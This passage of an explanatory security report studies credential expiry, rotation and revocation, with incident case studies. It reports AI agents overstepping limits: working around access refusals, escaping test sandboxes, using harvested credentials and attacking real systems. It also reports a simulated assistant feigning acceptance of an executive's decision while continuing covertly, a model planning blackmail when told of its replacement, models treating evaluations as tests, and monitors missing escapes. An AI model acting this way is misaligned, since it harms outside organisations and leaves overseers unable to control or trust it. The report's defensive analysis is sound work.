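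LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action. Once the person approves, LangChain carries out the action without checking whether the facts have changed since the agent asked. The model gets no chance to intervene, so even a perfectly obedient one could not have stopped the action. In 23 test runs where something had changed, LangChain carried out all 28 writes awaiting approval, though none had valid authority. With CommitGate added, the system refused all 28 in matching runs.

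The problem can arise without any outside change. All five models requested two edits to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both based on version 7. The first edit created version 8, which made the second approval out of date. LangChain still applied the second edit, while CommitGate blocked it each time.

Such strictness can cause unnecessary refusals. When an approval covered an entire version of a ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read was enough to cause a refusal, which happened 16 times across the five models. An operator can avoid this by tying approvals only to the facts that matter, but then has to identify those facts correctly.

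CommitGate adds little delay. It took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to admit an action than a simpler program that made the same decision, and it added less than a millisecond on average to a complete process lasting 47 to 57 milliseconds. These differences exclude the time spent issuing and using up reservations, because the simpler program did that too. Adding the whole process to an application without such checks would delay each action by about 50 milliseconds, which is still little for an agent that takes seconds to choose its next step.

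Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a proof checker, that if every protected action passes through a service that checks and acts in one step, each action that takes effect has a complete, valid justification. This central guarantee does not cover actions that bypass the service, facts the policy omits, or a compromised service or approval system. It also does not ensure that an approved action is wise. If PocketOS's hosting company had used commit-time authorization under a policy that let the token delete any volume, the deletion would still have gone through.

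The guarantee also doesn't cover information the agent has already obtained. An agent that has read a company's invoices still has their contents after its permission ends, and the storage service can't take them back by checking permission later.

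## What do AI agents do when access is refused?

When a credential expires, services refuse requests that use it, but the agent keeps running. The time limit contains the agent if it then stops or asks a person for help, but not if it finds and uses another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did after a credential mismatch.

### Workarounds in everyday use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Sometimes a site required a token or a fee for its data, and Claude got the data another way. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but suspended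 live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

"Most cases" here means most of the unintended actions Anthropic found, not most of the times Claude was refused access. A model that reaches a paywall and gives up would not be counted.

In a September 2026 system card, a document describing a new model's tests and risks, Anthropic also reports that unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored, and that they served the user's task rather than an independent goal. But most responses never involve the model being refused access. If one in 1,000 did, an overall rate of 0.01% could still mean that the model worked around one refusal in ten.

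In an overview of the risks of agents, Anthropic argues that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An expired credential can easily look like a technical fault, so an agent trying to finish its work may treat the refusal as another problem to fix unless someone has told it that expiry means it should stop.

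### Siren: a test with credentials in reach

Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure what agents do when they can get past a barrier. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, explain that it gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. The further details here come from a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The test has 26 types of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The help outside may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may urge the agent to search or to hurry, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use anything outside. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first so that an escape harms nobody.

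Anthropic distinguishes between an agent reaching outside its sandbox and using what it finds there. It counts the use as misaligned only if the agent had no reasonable grounds to think it was allowed. Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rates were between 0.6% and 1.6% (also reported in Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*). These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

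Another set of figures appeared two weeks earlier, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These rates are higher than Siren's rates of misuse, perhaps because they include uses that the agent had some reason to think were allowed. In both sets, the rate fell by more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better, but thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped.

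Anthropic cautions that the rates don't translate directly into risks in real work. The scenarios are unusually tempting, which would inflate the rates, but the models may recognise a test, which could lower them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a separate audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, investigators found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

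In Siren, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when their instructions described the sandbox and its limits and required them to stop and report if they lacked permission. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. Similarly, in the study of revoked approvals, a plain notice stopped nearly all unauthorised changes by the three strongest models. An operator who uses short-lived credentials should therefore make sure that each refusal includes a message saying that the agent's authority has ended and what to do next, because an agent that receives only an error code has to guess.

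Anthropic then added a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and a system called auto mode, which checks each command before it runs. With all these measures in place, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Auto mode can block a command whatever the model is trying to do, so this result doesn't mean Mythos 5 had become willing to stop.

### Agents that kept going

AI agents were much more persistent in security exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

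In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 looked for a way past each obstacle it met. When it could not pay for something it needed to open an account, it found a free alternative. It then published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. A time limit on the credentials Mythos 5 started with would not have affected the ones it collected from other people.

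Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw, to test what would have made them stop. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had originally attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It was more responsive than Mythos 5, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had originally stopped on its own once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of the restarted runs.

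In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it could not abort its task. An agent that is willing to stop still needs a way to do so, such as a command that ends the job or a person who will answer.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

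The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the problems most pronounced in Mythos 5, with similar results in models from several providers. In the simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. If an issuer asks an agent whether its next step is acceptable, the agent may therefore correctly say no and still take the step.

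An agent's promise to stop is also unreliable. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude played Atlas, an assistant at an AI company, and found conflicting results in a safety test. The fictional chief executive reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead anyway. Atlas replied that it respected the decision, then continued working behind the scenes. Its instructions encouraged persistence by telling it to do the right thing "even when it's hard", but an operator who read only the reply would have thought Atlas had accepted the decision.

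These cases probably exaggerate how ordinary agents respond to an expired token. In the security exercises, people had asked the models to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. After finding the fourth incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The exercises are better evidence about agents that already have a strong reason to continue, which short-lived authority is most needed to contain.

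### Does a deadline make an agent act sooner?

A time limit could also change when a misaligned agent acts. Suppose an agent wants to copy 4,800 customer records unnoticed. If its authority has no end date, it can copy ten records a minute over an eight-hour working day, or wait for weeks until people pay less attention. If it expects to lose access permanently in 15 minutes, it has a reason to start at once, because any delay uses up the only time it has. The operator then also loses the days or weeks in which someone might have discovered the agent's aim before it acted.

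The argument depends on the agent expecting its access to end. Automatic renewal removes the pressure created by that expectation but also the containment, whereas a strict check at renewal creates both.

Some evidence suggests that pressure makes models behave worse. *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, an article on the news site Blockport, reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity inside an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. In one test, the model read that its company would soon replace it and drafted a plan to blackmail an executive. Replacement is more drastic than an expiring token, so this is only weak evidence of how a model would respond to a routine deadline.

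The counter-argument is that an agent in a hurry is easier to notice. An agent with 15 minutes to copy 4,800 records must take 320 a minute, while one with eight hours can take ten. An alarm set at 100 a minute would catch only the faster one. A hurried agent also has less time to learn what the operator monitors, and may make more failed requests.

Speed helps catch an agent only if the harm takes many requests and someone responds in time. A single call that deletes a database looks the same however fast the agent is working. OpenAI's agent made thousands of failed attempts during its attack on Hugging Face, yet kept its access until the fifth day. The type of monitoring also matters. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the behaviour from the security exercises, those that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos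 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

A deadline combined with an automatic limit on the rate of copying probably helps the operator contain slow theft. When a harm takes only one call, a deadline may make it happen sooner without making it easier to stop.

### The cost of frequent refusals

An agent can be refused access more often when its credentials are shorter-lived. In an eight-hour job, a 60-minute credential expires seven times before the end and a 15-minute one expires 31 times. Suppose the agent is refused each time and then has to obtain new authority. If it works around each refusal with probability w, the chance that it does so at least once in n refusals is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ.

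The values of w in the table come from the rates at which Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside their sandbox. The table also covers the case where a usable credential or file is within reach at only one in 20 refusals.

| Model and surroundings | 60-minute credentials | 15-minute credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, always something in reach | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Mythos 5, something in reach at 1 refusal in 20 | 13% | 46% |
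| Mythos 5.2, always something in reach | 20% | 62% |
| Mythos 5.2, something in reach at 1 refusal in 20 | 1% | 5% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Siren-like scenarios are more tempting than most work, and the formula treats refusals as independent, although an agent that stops at one refusal will probably stop at the next. But the comparison shows why a shorter window can be worse for an agent that handles refusal badly, and how much the operator gains by removing other credentials. If the operator starts with 15-minute credentials, removing the others reduces Mythos 5.2's risk from 62% to 5%, while lengthening the window to an hour instead reduces it only to 20%.

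The safest place for other credentials is outside the agent's environment. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be extracted, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path.

An operator can also use the refusal as a warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment or tries to escape it. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If an agent started searching for other credentials after its own expired, a similar response would stop it before it found any it could use.

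Renewing credentials before they expire, as AWS does on its servers, avoids these refusals, but then expiry no longer contains the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise tying the credential to the length of the job, which is a better compromise for an agent whose main fault is eagerness. Its authority then ends when its work is done, so it has little reason to seek more authority. This wouldn't help with an agent that has aims of its own, because it would still have a reason to continue after finishing the job.

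## Does scheduled rotation shut out an intruder?

An operator can't tie every credential to a single job. Passwords and many API keys stay in use for months, so operators often rotate them on a schedule, such as every 90 days, to lock out anyone who has secretly obtained a current one. How well this works depends on how soon the intruder can get its replacement.

### FlipIt, a game of secret takeovers

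*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a key or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move. The defender's move might be a key rotation, and the attacker's might be a new theft. The players cannot see each other's moves, so a player finds out who had control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time spent in control, minus a penalty for each move.

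The simplest strategy is to move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. Suppose both players do this, and the attacker moves *a* times a day and the defender *d* times. If the attacker is slower, the chance that a theft falls between two particular rotations is a/d. The theft is equally likely to come at any point in that interval, so the attacker then has control for half of it on average. The attacker's overall share of the time is therefore

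a/(2d), if a is at most d.

If the attacker is faster, the same reasoning with the roles swapped gives the defender d/(2a), which leaves the attacker with

1 − d/(2a), if a is at least d.

An attacker who steals the key every hour has control 98% of the time if the defender rotates it daily. Rotating it every ten minutes cuts that to 8%. Reducing it to 1% would take a rotation every 72 seconds.

Fast rotation can also make an attack unprofitable. Suppose each theft costs the attacker as much as an hour of control is worth. If the defender rotates more often than every two hours, a theft at a random moment brings less than an hour of control on average, so a rational attacker gives up. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply this idea to a company with 10,000 keys. They assume that stealing all the keys costs $10,000 and that each key is worth $4 a year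 to the thief, so the thief must keep them for three months to break even. Rotating the keys slightly more often than every three months removes the profit, even for a thief who strikes right after each rotation. At $1 per rotation, the company pays about $4 per key per year to prevent an estimated loss of $200.

### When the attacker can see the rotation

The two formulas assume that the attacker doesn't know when rotations happen, but an attacker can notice a rotation because the stolen key stops working. An attacker who learns that the defender rotates a key every midnight can steal the new one just after midnight and keep it for almost the whole day. Bowers and colleagues consider a fixed 90-day password reset a poor defense because an attacker who knows the schedule can leave the defender with practically no control.

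An attacker can learn the rotation schedule during the attack. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) describes a learning program that played FlipIt against a defender with a fixed schedule. Each time the program moved, it found out when the defender had last moved, and it learned from this to move right after each rotation.

Van Dijk and colleagues propose random timing as a remedy. The defender draws the intervals between rotations from an exponential distribution, so knowing the time since the last rotation doesn't help predict the next one. If the defender rotates the key λ times a day on average and the attacker steals it every δ days, the attacker's share is (1 − e^(−λδ))/(λδ). The table shows the attacker's share for one theft a day and an average of one rotation a day.

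| Defender's timing | Attacker knows nothing about the timing | Attacker learns at each theft when the last rotation was |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, once a day | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Random, once a day on average | 63% | 63% |

Random timing does slightly worse against an uninformed attacker because some intervals are long, but it does much better against an observant one.

Scheduled rotation is still a weak defense if thefts are cheap. Bowers and colleagues consider a company email account that is worth about $2 a day and costs $17 per password reset. If stealing a password costs the attacker $4, the defender's best random schedule is to reset it every 289 days on average, and the attacker controls the account about 94% of the time. If stealing a password costs $20, resetting it every ten days on average makes the attacker give up, but the resets cost 85% of what the account is worth. The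 dollar figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the answer depends on the price of a new theft.

Random timing also loses its advantage if the attacker can constantly check whether a stolen key still works, because the attacker then notices each rotation almost immediately and can start trying to steal the new key. In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) analyse an attacker who sees every rotation at once but needs time to steal the key again. They prove that if the attacker responds in the same way after each rotation, evenly spaced rotations are as good for the defender as any other timing.

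This version fits machine credentials better than the original game, because a service rejects an old key on the next request. Rotation then keeps an attacker out if the interval is shorter than the time a new theft takes. If a theft takes exactly an hour, the attacker has control for 23 hours a day with daily rotation, and never with ten-minute rotation.

### Several keys, and an insider

Most systems have more than one key. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources, with one version in which the attacker must control all of them and another in which any one is enough. If an hourly thief has each of ten keys 8% of the time, and the thefts are independent, the thief has at least one key 58% of the time but almost never has all ten. Frequent rotation therefore protects much less when each key opens the same database on its own than when an intruder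 needs all of them.

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider who already has legitimate access. The insider may steal for personal gain, leak information by accident, or accept payment from the attacker. In each case, the defender loses a fraction γ of what it controls, so a defender in control for a share *x* of the time keeps only x(1 − γ), before subtracting the cost of moves.

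If a defender rotates credentials every ten minutes and a thief steals them once an hour, the defender is in control 92% of the time. An insider who takes 30% of that time reduces the defender's share to 64%, and even continuous rotation could not raise it above 70%. A misaligned agent resembles this insider because it misuses access that the defender granted and still believes is under control.

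In the equilibria that Jiao and colleagues calculate, the defender comes out ahead only by moving faster than the attacker. But a malicious insider steals only when the defender controls enough to make theft worthwhile. Making rotation easier lets the defender keep more control, which can attract an insider and leave the defender worse off.

### When harm does not grow with time

All these results use time in control as the measure of harm. That measure suits a spy who reads messages as they arrive, since an attacker in control 8% of the time would see roughly 8% of them. Van Dijk and colleagues say the game suits attackers who want persistent control, not those with "a one-time mission".

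A defender who controls the database 92% of the time would still probably lose it at the first theft if the thief needs only one destructive act. Suppose the thief steals the credential every hour and the credential rotates every ten minutes. Each theft then gives the thief control for five minutes on average. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the chance that at least that much time remains before the next rotation is 98.5%, the same as the window model gives for a ten-minute credential.

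Spying doesn't always fit the assumption either. The bulk export of Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes, so this thief would have nearly a 70% chance of finishing it after one theft. Even brief access could expose years of messages.

*When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) covers two kinds of harm. In its model, the attacker starts again immediately after each rotation and takes some time to succeed. In one case, the defender's loss grows from the time the attacker succeeds until the next rotation. In the other, the defender suffers the full loss as soon as the attacker succeeds.

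Suppose an attacker always needs an hour to gain control after each rotation. Rotating every two hours instead of every 24 reduces the share of time the attacker is in control from 96% to 50%. But an attacker who wants to delete something can still do it before the next rotation, and only an interval of an hour or less prevents that.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a way for defenders to learn a good interval from past compromises. This could work for a large social network, where many users suffer similar attacks and each loss is small. It would be little help to a company that could lose its only database in the first attack.

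### An experiment on forced password changes

In FlipIt, the defender regains control with every move. A real rotation achieves this only if the attacker can't work out the new secret from the old one.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this with data from the University of North Carolina, which made its staff and students change their passwords every three months. They obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that lets a computer check a guess without storing the password. The researchers cracked 31,075 of the passwords, which gave them 7,752 accounts where they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced.

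For each account, the researchers took a known old password and picked a later one at random. A program then tried to find the later password by altering the old one as people often do, for example by increasing a digit ("tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2"), swapping one symbol for another or moving a block of characters. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to train the program on which alterations to try first, and tested it on the rest.

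The most thorough version of the program found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average for each success. This result applies to offline attacks, where the attacker can check millions of guesses against something like an encrypted file. A login page usually allows only a few guesses. A simpler version, which made one alteration at a time from a list of 50, found 17% of the later passwords and needed fewer than five guesses on average when it succeeded. With a strict limit of five guesses, the success rate was 13%.

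The program did better against users who had already altered an old password in this way, with its offline success rate rising to 63%. Stronger passwords did not reliably protect accounts. The program succeeded against 54% of accounts in the fifth with the weakest passwords and 22% in the next fifth, but 40% to 44% in the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have put effort into a good password may be reluctant to invent another.

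The sample contains only accounts where the researchers had already cracked a password, so the rates may be too high for users in general. If the program had failed on every account they left out, the 41% would fall to 31%. But the program tried only a limited set of alterations, and a better one might guess more passwords.

Even on the published figures, the forced change defeated this attack in 59% of accounts when the attacker could guess offline, and in 87% when the attacker had five guesses at a login page. That is a real benefit against an intruder who wants to keep coming back, but a rule meant to shut intruders out should do far better. The researchers judged the benefit too small to justify the annoyance to users, and suggested dropping forced expiry, perhaps in exchange for much stronger passwords. They couldn't test whether expiry also makes people choose weaker passwords, because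 they had no comparable accounts without it. They also accepted that expiry doesn't help against an attacker who does all the damage immediately.

### What NIST says now

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that services must not require periodic password changes. The previous edition only advised against them. A service must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

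NIST explained in its FAQ on that edition that people tend to choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them. It added that people often change them predictably, such as by increasing a number, so the new password gives a "false sense of security". The North Carolina experiment directly supports the point about predictable changes, but not the one about weaker choices.

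The guidelines still recommend time limits for login sessions. The limit is 30 days at the lowest of three security levels, 24 hours at the middle level and 12 hours at the highest. Sessions should also end after an hour of inactivity at the middle level and after 15 minutes at the highest. NIST therefore objects to making people invent new secrets on a schedule, not to expiry in general.

### What carries over to machine credentials

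When software properly generates a 128-bit key, the key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing the previous key doesn't narrow them down. The 41% success rate and NIST's concerns about weak choices and predictable changes therefore don't apply to random machine credentials. If a thief has only a copy of a random key, scheduled rotation shuts the thief out, provided the owner generates a new key and disables the old one.

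NIST's advice to wait for evidence of compromise is also less suitable for machines. Software can replace a key without anyone having to memorise the new one, and doing so on a schedule replaces stolen keys even when nobody has noticed the theft.

But the experiment's broader lesson does carry over: a new secret offers no protection if the intruder can get it. An intruder may be able to guess a new password, but the danger with a new machine credential is usually in its delivery, because an intruder who can still read the place where the old key was stored can often read the new one there too. The operator therefore has to cut off the intruder's access to the places where new keys arrive before rotation can work. Rotation in response to a known intrusion can fail too, as it did at Trivy, an open-source security scanner.

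A misbehaving agent that uses its own credential receives each new key from the operator's system. In FlipIt's terms, it regains control immediately after every rotation at no cost, so randomizing the rotation times makes no difference.

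## When has rotating or revoking credentials made things worse?

An operator who replaces a credential may hand the new one to an intruder, provoke the intruder into retaliating, or lock out the legitimate service. Some operators have found rotation so risky that they stopped doing it. Incidents between 2021 and 2026 illustrate all four failures.

### Trivy: leaking the replacement

Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it inside automated builds, which also hold the secrets needed to publish their software. On 27 February 2026, an attacker extracted secrets from an automated build at Aqua Security, the company that makes Trivy. They included the token of aqua-bot, an account that Aqua's automation used across many projects. At least 33 automated workflows relied on that token, according to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026).

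Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials. OSV's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), explains that this rotation "was not atomic", meaning that Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The process took a few days, during which an attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.

An operator in this position is unlikely to replace the compromised credential first. Suppose an intruder holds one working token that can read an organisation's stored secrets, and the organisation replaces 20 credentials, including that token, one at a time in random order. The chance of disabling the intruder's token first is one in 20. On average, the intruder will be able to read about half of the other new credentials before the token is disabled.

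In the second attack, at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker used the aqua-bot account to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool that runs Trivy in GitHub builds, so that builds using those labels ran code that stole their credentials. The scan then ran as usual, which made the theft hard to notice. More than 10,000 workflows referred to the companion tool. Aqua contained the attack about three hours later.

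Proulx initially reported that Aqua had never rotated the aqua-bot token, which would have easily explained the second attack. Another researcher, Adnan Khan, then found contrary evidence in the public records of a scheduled job that depended on the token. The job failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March, then started working again. This suggests that Aqua disabled the old token early on 28 February and that the job had no working replacement for about 36 hours.

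The correction makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that a replacement credential leaked, because the attacker was able to act as aqua-bot long after the original token had apparently stopped working. Proulx left open how the attacker got back in, and OSV says only that the attacker could have read the new secrets. Aqua Security's own account, *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), says that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker kept some access through credentials that were still valid. Both explanations could be true, since one overlooked credential may have been enough to read the replacements for others.

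Aqua's next attempt to shut the attacker out failed too. On 22 March, three days after the company had contained the second attack, the attacker published two more malicious versions of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua eventually reset everything, and the project announced in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (itaysk, 2026) that no previously issued credential was still valid. By then the campaign had spread to other companies' software, including LiteLLM (Microsoft, 2026), the gateway whose compromise prompted Hartman's proposal for a two-part broker.

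Short lifetimes might have helped. If every credential had expired within a week, any that Aqua overlooked on 1 March would have stopped working before the second attack. But an attacker who could read each replacement would still have had access.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, is a clearer example of a company overlooking a credential. The TanStack malware ran on its build machines on 11 May 2026, and the company rotated the credentials it believed had leaked. It acknowledges in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that it missed one. Someone first misused that credential 60 hours after the malware ran, then copied all the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. A two-day limit on the credential would have stopped this even though the company had overlooked it.

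Grafana's second response was much broader. Within about three and a half hours of confirming the compromise, it suspended every application connected to its GitHub account, including those it had no reason to suspect. It later froze non-critical code changes and reopened each repository only after reviewing it and moving it to a broker that issues short-lived, narrow credentials. This order avoids Trivy's problem because the intruder loses access before the company issues new credentials, but it also stops the company's own work.

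### TanStack: malware that punished revocation

Security teams usually revoke a stolen token first and clean up the infected computer afterwards, because the thief can use the token for as long as it works. The malware that attackers spread through TanStack's packages in May 2026 made that order dangerous.

On developers' computers, the malware installed a background program that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub refused the token, the program was set to delete the user's home directory, where people keep most of their files (Snyk, *TanStack npm packages compromised*, 2026). Someone who revoked the token would have had 30 seconds on average, and at most a minute, to find and stop the program. Snyk therefore told victims to disable the program before revoking anything.

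Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how the software company responded to a possible infection. Before changing any credentials, it told all engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs on their own. It then scanned every company computer from a central system, so that nobody had to investigate their own machine. If the scan had found an infection, Infinum planned to disconnect the computer, copy its contents as evidence and only then replace the secrets. The scan found none, so the plan remains untested.

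The trap may not have worked everywhere. *Mini Shai-Hulud*, a newsletter article by prosperinai, reports that the first version's delete command failed on modern Linux systems, though the security company Wiz found an updated version. Wiz also found that the program stopped on its own after 24 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Waiting a day would still be a poor way to avoid the trap, because the thief could keep using the token.

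A similar trap appeared in August in malware that spread through two other families of JavaScript packages, keyv and cacheable. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that this version ran a command the attacker could change remotely, so defenders who revoked a token could not know whether they would trigger a deletion, a new infection or nothing. The technique was also easier to copy by then because, as Akamai reports, someone had publicly released the May malware's code.

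Marinho recommends disconnecting the infected computer from the network first, then saving evidence, removing the malware and replacing the credentials last. Disconnecting is safe because the program reacts only when GitHub rejects the token, and an offline computer cannot receive that rejection. Disconnecting also stops the malware from sending out more data.

But disconnecting the computer doesn't disable any copy of the token the attacker already has, so every later step gives the attacker more time to use it. In principle, the operator could revoke the token from another computer as soon as the infected one is offline, then leave the infected one offline until someone has removed the malware. That is safe only if no other infected computer is watching the same token. Infinum's central scan addresses this risk by looking for every infected computer before anyone revokes a token.

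Expiry could set off the same trap, since GitHub refuses expired tokens just as it refuses revoked ones. With a one-hour token, the deletion could come within about an hour of the theft, probably before anyone knew about the infection. The attacker would gain less from the trap, though, because it is meant to discourage the owner from cancelling a useful token, and this one would soon expire anyway.

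The August malware also left files in the projects it infected that could run it when a coding agent or editor opened the folder, even if nobody installed a package. An agent's computer could therefore be infected while the agent inspected someone else's code. A misaligned agent that can leave a program running could also set that program to do damage when the agent's credential is revoked. An operator who suspects an agent of serious misbehaviour should therefore cut off its computer's network access before revoking its credential, if the cutoff takes only seconds.

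### Cloudflare R2: breaking the service

On 21 March 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage during a routine credential rotation. Its R2 service stores files for customers, and a gateway receives their requests and uses the credential to reach the storage system. No intruder was involved; the R2 team replaces this credential regularly as a precaution. The times in the table come from *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025).

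| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | The team creates a new credential and keeps the old one working |
| 20:19 | It installs the new credential in the wrong environment |
| 20:37 | It deletes the old credential |
| 21:38 | Customers' requests begin to fail |
| 21:45 | Automatic alerts go off |
| 22:15 | The team creates another credential |
| 22:30 | It installs this one in the wrong environment too |
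| 22:36 | It discovers the mistake |
| 22:45 | It installs the credential correctly, and the service recovers |

The installation commands used a default environment unless the engineer named another one. The engineer didn't name one, so the new credential went to a development copy of the gateway, while the production gateway that served customers kept using the old credential. For 67 minutes, every attempt to store a file and about 35% of attempts to read one failed. Cloudflare lost no data.

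The team was slow to notice the mistake because the deletion took time to spread through the storage system. For 61 minutes after the team deleted the old credential, the production gateway kept using it without obvious trouble. The dashboards still looked healthy when the team checked them as the last step of its procedure. If the deletion had taken effect at once, requests would have started failing right after the step that caused the problem, and the team would probably have suspected it.

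Instead, the failures began an hour later and increased gradually, so the team suspected that the new credential was spreading slowly through the storage system. They created another one to force an update, but again left out the environment name when installing it. They found the real cause only by looking at the production gateway's release history. The repair then took nine minutes.

The revocation lag had falsely reassured the team, because the service kept working without showing which credential it was using. Cloudflare now logs part of the credential's identifier, and staff must confirm that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one. It also requires staff to rotate credentials through release software that enforces the choice of environment.

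### Microsoft: giving up on rotation

Outages like Cloudflare's can persuade an operator to stop rotating credentials. Microsoft stopped rotating the keys that signed login tokens for its consumer accounts in 2021, and in 2023 intruders used one of those keys to read senior American officials' email. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major incidents.

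A stolen signing key is more dangerous than a stolen token because the thief can create new tokens with it. Shortening the tokens' lifetimes barely helps, since the thief can replace each expired token for as long as the key is valid.

Microsoft stopped rotating the signing keys for its consumer login system entirely after a major cloud outage in 2021 was traced to the manual rotation process. It had designed the system more than 20 years before the review, and staff had replaced the keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft had automated rotation for business customers and intended to do the same for consumers, but had not done so by the time of the outage. It also had no system to warn staff that an active key was getting old. One key, issued in 2016, should have been retired in March 2021, but Microsoft had postponed this because it had difficulty strengthening the system.

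In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used the 2016 key to sign its own login tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email service also accepted it for business and government accounts. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. It had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

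The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. The intruders almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to regain access to the same mailboxes. Microsoft took this as a sign that invalidating the key had worked.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for ageing keys. That conclusion about the key is convincing, but whether rotation would have prevented the intrusion depends on how and when the group stole the key, which Microsoft could not establish. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation that relied on a file having contained the key, but it later found no evidence that the file had.

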